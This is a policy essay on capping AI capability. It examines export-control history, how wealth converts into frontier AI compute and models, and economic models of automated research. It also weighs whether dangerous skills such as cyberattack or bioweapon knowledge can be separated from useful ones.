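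Disputes continued even over the shorter lists. *Strategic Trade, Embargoes, and Imperfect Competition* (Kierzkowski, 1988) describes a quarrel in 1982 over American sanctions on a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors to the Soviet Union despite the sanctions. The American government stopped the work by making the parent company cut off the technical data it sent to France by telephone and satellite. One supplier could halt a factory on another continent because the factory had no substitute for its data, but the Soviet Union still finished the pipeline.

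### The effect on Soviet forces

CoCom didn't prevent a huge Soviet military build-up. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and by the 1970s its nuclear forces roughly matched those of the United States. The embargo may still have made these forces more expensive or less advanced. How much it weakened the Soviet armed forces is hard to tell, because nobody can observe the forces that the Soviet Union would have built with free access to Western goods.

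Becker reviewed the evidence for the US Defense Department and was sceptical of broad economic denial. It would work only if losing resources made Soviet leaders cut military spending and those cuts reduced Soviet military power, and he found these links either uncertain or slow. Soviet foreign trade equalled about 20% of the country's output in 1980, but the West did not control most of that trade, which was with other socialist countries and the developing world. He concluded that, over the long term, only selective denial of goods that specifically helped the Soviet military was likely to be effective.

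He prefers selective denial partly because it was all that the Western allies could agree on. His preference doesn't prove that selective denial had a large effect, but it fits Førland's definition, because an embargo does most damage where the target is furthest behind. By the 1980s, electronics seems to have made up about 80% of CoCom's list of goods with both military and civilian uses. Today's export controls on AI chips cover the same field.

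CoCom restricted Soviet imports of goods such as machine tools and computers, but it did not limit what the Soviet Union made at home. This makes it a less direct guide to a cap on AI than those goods suggest. A cap on AI capability would have to cover domestic production too, which requires inspectors as well as customs officers. For the same reason, CoCom's poor record against Soviet military power is little evidence of how well a treaty that controlled production on both sides would work.

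Neither Germany nor the Soviet Union could automate its own growth. A country that lost access to a machine had to train engineers and build factories before it could make a replacement, and much of an embargo's effect came from that delay. Automated engineers could shorten the delay and lower the cost of making the machine at home, so a good might stop being strategic in Førland's sense soon after a committee listed it. CoCom revised its embargo list every two or three years, and in three years an economy growing at Plan A's 85% a year would become more than six times as large.

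## How readily money buys frontier AI

Since 2023 several companies and states have tried to use their wealth to reach the frontier of AI, where the most capable models are. Their records are a more direct test of premise 1 than the embargoes, because all of them wanted to turn wealth into AI capability as fast as they could. A developer has to obtain chips, get them running, use them to make a model and then deploy it. Obtaining chips causes most of the delay, and returns diminish most when developers use compute to make a better model.

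### From money to running chips

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's stock-market prospectus. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At that rate the cash would have covered nearly six years of compute, but the company still had to wait for chips and data centres.

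Anthropic has reserved computing capacity years ahead. Tully counts contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, and Parekh gives a higher one of about $800 billion. The totals presumably differ because they include different commitments.

A rich buyer can also get compute within weeks by outbidding other users for existing chips. This is much faster than increasing the world's supply, which requires factories to make more chips, but it drives up the price. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. An authority that tracked only total chip production would miss these transfers.

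Installing AI chips adds little delay. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to get new hardware running. By the end of that year it needed only weeks. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. OpenAI's stock grew faster, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. They had perhaps 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would bring investment to $8 trillion in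 2030, several per cent of world output. At that point the wealth of the whole economy would start to limit AI.

### From compute to a better model

The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If Anthropic divided its roughly $6 billion of research compute the same way in the first half of 2026, its final runs cost about $600 million. A newcomer who already knew what to train could save most of the $6 billion.

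Returns to compute diminish steeply. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it:

**error = constant × compute^(−0.05)**

Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. At a fixed price of compute, a developer who raises the training budget from $100 million to $1 billion pays an extra $900 million to cut the error by about 11%. Cutting the remaining error by another 11% costs a further $9 billion.

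A small fall in error can make a model much more useful, though. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that the training methods stayed the same. They used a measure from the research group METR, which is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Task length rose in proportion to compute to the power of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives tasks about 2.8 times as long, although the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

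More compute also allows more of the experiments that improve methods. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's total research compute and the length of tasks its models could complete grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so a tenfold increase in compute accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in task length. That is a much larger gain than the error formula implies, but developers achieved it only by multiplying their spending year after year.

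In one model, AI progress slows by half if compute growth slows by half. Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits how fast methods improve. It would be wrong if AI systems did so much research that progress no longer depended on more chips.

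Developers have been quick to use finished models in their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Elsewhere the effect has been slow to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Strategic uses probably fall between these extremes, since an intelligence agency can adopt a model faster than a hospital system but doesn't have the developer's head start.

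### Three rich latecomers

The billionaire Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and hired experienced researchers from other laboratories. In 2024 the company built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in about four months. By July 2025, a little over two years after its founding, xAI had raised about $22 billion in shares and debt, and its Grok 4 model ranked first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

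xAI's lead was brief. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. By then xAI had become part of SpaceX, which rented all of Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* lists Google as also renting from SpaceX. xAI had bought chips and got them running faster than almost anyone, but a rival was willing to pay more for many of them than xAI expected to earn by using them.

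Meta had even more money. It invested about $72 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment, and at the end of that year it owned the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented. In June 2025, after a disappointing release, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's founder in charge of a new laboratory and offered leading researchers very large pay packages. In October 2026 Parekh counted Meta's Muse models among Claude's competitors, but seventeen months after the reorganisation Meta held neither of the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index.

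Meta's case also shows that outsiders may struggle to measure how readily money buys frontier AI. In mid-2025 Meta used about half its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and it could switch some of them to building language models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that this core business and frontier AI are not always cleanly separable at Meta or Google.

The Gulf states had money but needed US permission to buy advanced AI chips. In September 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. It was among the best models anyone could download, though well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The next month the United States extended its chip export controls to much of the Middle East. Two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, waited until November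 2025 for approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

The five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were all American, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). No Gulf developer was in the top two on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026. Gulf investment funds have bought shares in several American AI companies, which gives them income from frontier AI but little control over it.

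These cases suggest that money can bring a new developer close to the frontier in about two years if chips are for sale. They also show that the amount spent is a poor guide to who will lead, which supports the view that money converts inefficiently into capability. But a cap has to keep every developer below a fixed level of capability, and Meta might build a model above that level without ever leading the field.

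### Chinese laboratories with far less

The leading Chinese laboratories provide the opposite test. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* compares two of them, Z.ai and MiniMax, with Anthropic.

| Developer | Compute for research | Compute for serving customers | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Z.ai | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.31 billion |
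| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.32 billion |

Anthropic spent 23 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and 29 times as much as MiniMax. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by only four months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

By a rough calculation, the lag that Epoch AI found is surprisingly short. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score. If the 23-fold gap in research spending applied equally to training compute, Z.ai would be about 20 points behind. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Z.ai would trail by roughly 17 months, four times the lag that Epoch AI found.

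Part of the difference may come from the comparison itself, because research budgets include experiments as well as training, and a model can do better on public tests than in everyday work. Epoch AI suggests it may also arise because a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many of the expensive experiments and put more of its compute into training. Such a company can also train on answers from stronger models.

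Spending at the frontier makes it cheaper for everyone who follows to turn money into AI capability. A poor actor may need only a small fraction of the leader's wealth to reach the same capability a few months later. A cap that held back the leaders would also slow the followers, who would have nobody to copy. An actor who secretly broke the cap would have to pay for the failed experiments as well as the successful ones.

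### What American export controls withheld

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips and stayed within the rules, and Chinese companies bought it until the United States tightened the limits a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research.

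Other chips arrived illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries.

Even so, the chip controls have hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind the frontier since October 2025. A shortage of compute might explain this, but so might faster progress at American companies or a decision by some Chinese developers to keep their best models closed.

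Money has been least effective at replacing the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. Export controls have been tightest on these machines, which have only one supplier, ASML, and are too large to smuggle. ASML has never delivered its most advanced type to China. The Chinese government created a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry in 2024, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

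Rankings may understate what the controls achieved, because an index measures one copy of a model at a time. A laboratory with few chips might build a model almost as good as the leader's but run far fewer copies of it. Running fewer copies would greatly limit the automated workforce that a government might fear from a rival, but it would do little to stop a single person from using the model to design a pathogen.

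### When money can hire machines

Rudolf Laine argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that AI able to replace human labour (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would make money much more powerful. Exceptional talent is hard to buy at present because it is rare, it often takes an expert to recognise, and many of the best people care about other things more than pay. By contrast, anyone with enough chips could copy an AI that had proved itself as a researcher.

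Meta's pay packages illustrate the problem that Laine expects AI to remove. Meta had the chips but not enough of the few people who knew how to use them well. If a model could do their work, the company could turn more of its advertising profits directly into research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, so the supply of such labour could be large.

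Laine's critics mostly doubted that the present owners of capital would benefit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, replied in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that people who leave all their decisions to AI systems would gradually lose control of what they own, as landed aristocrats did when industry created new sources of wealth. Other readers doubted that property rights would survive the change. These objections concern who would own the wealth, and they leave Laine's point about conversion largely intact, because whoever controlled the chips could still use them to run AI researchers.

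Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without more compute or staff. Better AI makes research more productive, and research makes AI better, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. They calculate that this loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capability makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That works out to only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the effect seems to be growing, so it could reach 15% later.

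Google DeepMind's experience fits that estimate. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The following month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

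Better models also earn more revenue, which can buy the compute to train still better ones. From the first quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, roughly the period of those 16 points, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 31-fold, or 24% a point, while its spending on compute grew sixfold, or 12% a point. Some of the revenue growth came from new customers who would have arrived anyway, but the difference suggests that the company's ability to obtain and use chips grew much more slowly than its ability to pay for them.

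Anthropic is betting that the research loop will get stronger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

### People or chips as the bottleneck

Two different shortages could limit what automated researchers achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips supplies. Research needs every kind of task, and people have to do whatever AI can't. However many AI researchers a company runs, its research output can't exceed:

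**ceiling = output of the human staff alone × (1 − share AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The table applies the model to a company whose AI labour is 10 or 100 times its human staff. It gives research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | Unlimited |
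|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 370 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a company gains very little by buying ten times as many chips, because its people are the bottleneck. When AI can do 90% of them, the same purchase multiplies research about sixfold. Laine's argument is therefore weak for today's partial automation but becomes much stronger as AI takes over the last tasks. An enforcer who expects money to buy little AI progress because it has bought little in the past could be proved wrong by a fairly small improvement in what AI can do.

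Tadepalli then estimates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. This would require returns above 1 on both the range of tasks and the efficiency of AI labour. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty. Acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle in 80% of simulations. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, so a compute shortage could prevent an acceleration that the model predicts.

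If AI progress can accelerate with fixed chips and staff, a cap on wealth would not stop it, even one that froze the economy, because an AI company would already have everything it needed. If it can't, the company would have to keep buying compute, and a limit on either money or chips would slow progress.

### Two competing blocs

Wealth, chips and AI could also reinforce one another at the scale of whole countries. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leading bloc and a following bloc. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware, and in some versions other capital. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's methods and catches up in adoption, which narrows the gaps.

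The gaps can widen in three ways. One is for AI to improve itself so quickly that a lead in quality grows on its own. Another needs no such self-improvement and depends on the strength of the link between quality and use. If there is enough hardware, the gaps widen when:

**effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the use gap closes**

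In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year by themselves, and each effect has a strength of 0.9. The product of the effects, 0.81, is far greater than the product of the closing rates, 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another example, the closing rates are both 0.25 and the effects are 0.05 and 0.1. The product of the effects, 0.005, is then less than that of the closing rates, 0.0625, so the follower catches up. When hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away in a third way, by using its higher income to buy chips faster than its lead in chips erodes.

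Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The blocs converged in about 20% of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made divergence more extreme. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month lead and slow investment, and in 62% of runs with a two-year lead and fast investment.

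These percentages reflect the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew the parameter that determines whether a quality lead grows by itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the choice of range alone made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. The runs with a positive value account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The short lag of Chinese models is some evidence that the real value has been negative so far. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so its results apply more to a future economy than to the present one.

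Sytsma's most useful result for a cap concerns export controls. Once the leader was five times richer, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its construction of new hardware. At medium strength, these controls prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases where wealth and use were driving the divergence, but in only 6% of those where AI was improving itself. The strongest controls raised these figures to 93% and 12%. Acting earlier helped most in the self-improvement cases, but strong controls still succeeded in only about a quarter of them.

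## Whether useful AI skills can be separated from dangerous ones

Useful AI needs chips, money and researchers as much as dangerous AI does, so limiting them also holds back the ordinary economy. An authority could try to avoid this by limiting the finished models instead. Companies could sell AI that drafts contracts or plans deliveries, but they would have to leave out skills that help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons. Inspectors would still have to stop developers from using the same chips to train unrestricted models. But if restricted models worked nearly as well, most people would have little reason to want unrestricted ones, and the economy could grow using AI without the dangerous skills.

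### Scores that rise together

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks scored in a standard way. A model that does well on one usually does well on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured this tendency in 77 openly available language models, using tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models. A single combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. Among models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, the first combination rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, which suggests that adding compute improves all these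 skills together.

Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which included four benchmarks meant to imitate paid work. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks, one component accounted for 79% of the variation. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate group under a rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in its economic scores, and a more detailed description of those other scores raised this only to 81%.

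Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that comparing models released years apart makes skills look more closely linked than they are, because later models are better at almost everything. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to be confident that it really fell. Skills may also be becoming less closely linked. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once developers began training models specially for reasoning. The 64% figure comes from only four models.

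Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for those in different subjects. At 0.73, one score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.73² = 0.53). Suppose an authority allowed only models of average general ability or below, hoping to exclude any with a strong dangerous skill. If scores follow a bell curve, a model of exactly average ability would still have about a 7% chance of being more than one standard deviation above average at the dangerous skill, compared with 16% for a model chosen at random. A limit on general ability would help, but it would let through some models that the authority wanted to stop.

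A correlation between benchmark scores can't show whether a developer could remove one skill and keep the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the correlation. Either a single underlying ability improves performance on every task, or the abilities are unrelated and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at operating computers but less good at advanced mathematics and interpreting images. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, this is slight evidence that developers get the skills they work on. Better evidence would come from leaving a dangerous skill out of a model's training and seeing whether the model acquires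 it anyway.

### Skill at coding and skill at attacking software

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, came close to testing whether useful AI skills can be separated from dangerous ones. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. It became good at finding and exploiting software flaws because Anthropic trained it to code, reason and work by itself.

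The public evidence that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a large jump is stronger for exploiting software flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious software flaws as their 2025 average. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on that budget. The volunteers who maintain curl, which is heavily checked software, had already searched it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one.

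Coding and security are hard to separate because programmers need to recognise flaws to repair them. Removing that ability from an AI model would make it useless to the people defending the software and less valuable as a programmer, one of the jobs companies most want AI to do.

The US government's restrictions on these models in June 2026 show how a crude attempt to separate dangerous skills from useful ones can block both. Fable 5 is the public version of the Mythos model, and Epoch AI reported that it also had the highest score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the bar covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explains in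 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. People who wanted help with mathematics lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, as did anyone who wanted to use it to attack a network. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of national security concerns.

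Fable 5 returned with more targeted restrictions. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that, under an agreement with the government, Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from answering some security questions and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) adds that some routine coding and debugging would go to the weaker model too. This sacrifices much less than a ban, but some ordinary programmers get worse results.

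Anthropic also restricts its strongest models by customer, offering Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Such controls can keep a dangerous skill away from criminals while hospitals and banks benefit from it, but the skill remains in the model. The controls are therefore of little use to a government that fears what the developer, or another state that has stolen the model, might do with it.

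### Biology

General and dangerous skills seem to rise together in biology as well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' overall ability with their grasp of laboratory procedures, which honest researchers and attackers both need. More capable models tended to understand the procedures better, and training a model to reason often improved its understanding further. However, the measure of overall ability included some biology questions, which explains part of the correlation. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters, reports that leading models now outscore human experts on biology tests and are still improving.

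General-purpose models have also begun to do work that scientists used to give to specialised ones. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five targets OpenAI chose. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Many medicines are proteins that attach to a chosen target, so this skill could be very valuable.

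The result suggests that an authority could not keep AI out of advanced biology just by banning specialised biology models. But specialised models helped OpenAI supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so restricting access to them might still slow down someone with a strong general model and bad intentions.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

The most direct evidence that separation can work comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some models learned from ordinary data, and others from data without documents on subjects related to biological weapons. To find these documents, the researchers searched for suspicious terms, then used a small AI model to judge only the documents that contained them. This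 kept the filtering to less than 1% of the total compute.

The filtered models did very badly on questions about the missing subjects, but the researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills. They then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods, which try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them.

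However, the filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it along with a question, as a search engine might. Filtering had not removed their ability to read and reason. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and a much stronger model might use the ordinary biology in its training data to work out some of what had been filtered out.

The contrast with Mythos Preview suggests that how much usefulness a model loses when a dangerous skill is removed depends on what makes the skill dangerous. Some dangers depend on specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents and that few customers need. Leaving these out makes a model only slightly less useful. Skill at attacking software, however, comes largely from ordinary programming and reasoning, so no small set of documents contains it. A developer could remove every text about security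 and still produce a model that was good at finding mistakes in code. The ability to do AI research, which matters most to people who fear rapid AI progress, is probably more like skill at attacking software, since it draws on programming, mathematics and the planning of experiments.

### Narrow tools

Another approach is to build systems that are good at only one thing. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could do nothing else.

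Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI that is capable, general and autonomous all at once, which would favour systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be general and act by itself but have limited abilities, and a very able general system might answer questions without being able to act. The developers of these three systems would be liable for harm only if they were at fault. If a system had all three properties, its developer's executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The developer could avoid strict liability by proving that the system was safe and controllable, and a judge could halt work that was clearly dangerous.

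This approach steers companies towards safer products without forbidding anything they can show to be safe. But limits on autonomy are easy to get around. An outsider can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing a program that carries out its answers and reports the results back to it. Limits on generality are harder to get around, because a customer can't easily teach a Go program to write software. They cost more, though, since a company that replaced one general model with hundreds of narrow ones would have to develop each separately. And a narrow system can still be dangerous if its one skill can be used to cause harm.

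### RAND's estimate of the cost

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimated how much growth a country would lose by allowing AI only as a tool. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that controllable tools could bring most of what people want from AI, including better health care. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, replies that agents will outperform tools at almost everything. Sytsma tried to put a number on the difference by simulating two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI workers can replace them, both in ordinary jobs and in research. The output of each economy is:

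**Tool World: K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65**

**Agent World: K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × AI agents))^0.65**

K is the stock of buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. The number of agents depends on how much compute the economy has bought, and compute gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also start to grow faster than the stock of compute.

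Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, but the number of researchers grows only slowly. In Agent World, the economy can add as many AI researchers as its compute can run. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Size in 2045 at median growth (2025 = 1) |
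|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.4 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 2.5 |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. Sytsma reports that by 2045 Agent World is 3.6 times as large on average, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, it is about 1.7 times as large. At those rates, a country that allowed only tools would be about 40% poorer in 2045 than it could have been, but still about 50% richer than in 2025.

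The true cost of allowing only tools may be lower, because several assumptions favour Agent World. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace human workers perfectly, and that the economy adjusts to them without unemployment or political resistance. He intends the result as an upper bound. The model also assumes that tools raise output only by speeding up research, so a tool that let an accountant handle twice as many clients would add nothing directly to Tool World's output. Including such gains would make Tool World grow faster and narrow the gap. On the other hand, growth in Agent World is far below the 85% a year in Plan A, and if agents could produce growth like that, giving them up would cost much more.

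The model also estimates the growth lost under a broader restriction than filtering. Tool World forbids AI workers of every kind, including agents that pack boxes or answer customers' letters. With filtering, an economy could use these agents without letting them learn about biological weapons, and it might then keep most of Agent World's growth.

Keeping agents out of research would probably slow growth more. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where they make up at least 90%, it grows over 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. Those runs also tend to have the most agents in ordinary jobs, so research can't explain all of the difference. Still, the result suggests a conflict between growth and capping AI capability, because automated research is what supporters of a cap most want to limit.

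Sytsma then calculated that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost output, depending on how much the planner dislikes risk. These figures are modest because most of the extra output arrives late and Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year. For the least cautious planner, Tool World would need 23% more output to be as attractive as Agent World. By the same formula, that planner would prefer Tool World if agents brought more than about a 10% chance of an immediate catastrophe that destroyed all output until 2045. More cautious planners would give up agents at a lower risk. These calculations stop in 2045, and a permanent ban on agents would forgo far more output if the output gap kept growing.

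### A limit on general ability

If developers can't remove the most dangerous skills alone, they could agree to limit a model's overall capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a version of this on 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit over time. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Unlike Tool World, their plan would let the economy use any kind of agent below the current limit.

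A limit needs a measure, and Altman and Brockman suggested one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Then:

**perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next**

The typical probability here is the geometric mean over the whole passage. If it is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing at random among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity equals e raised to the prediction error, which falls as a power of training compute. If the error is 2, the perplexity is about 7.4. Ten times the compute would lower the error to about 1.78 and the perplexity to about 5.9.

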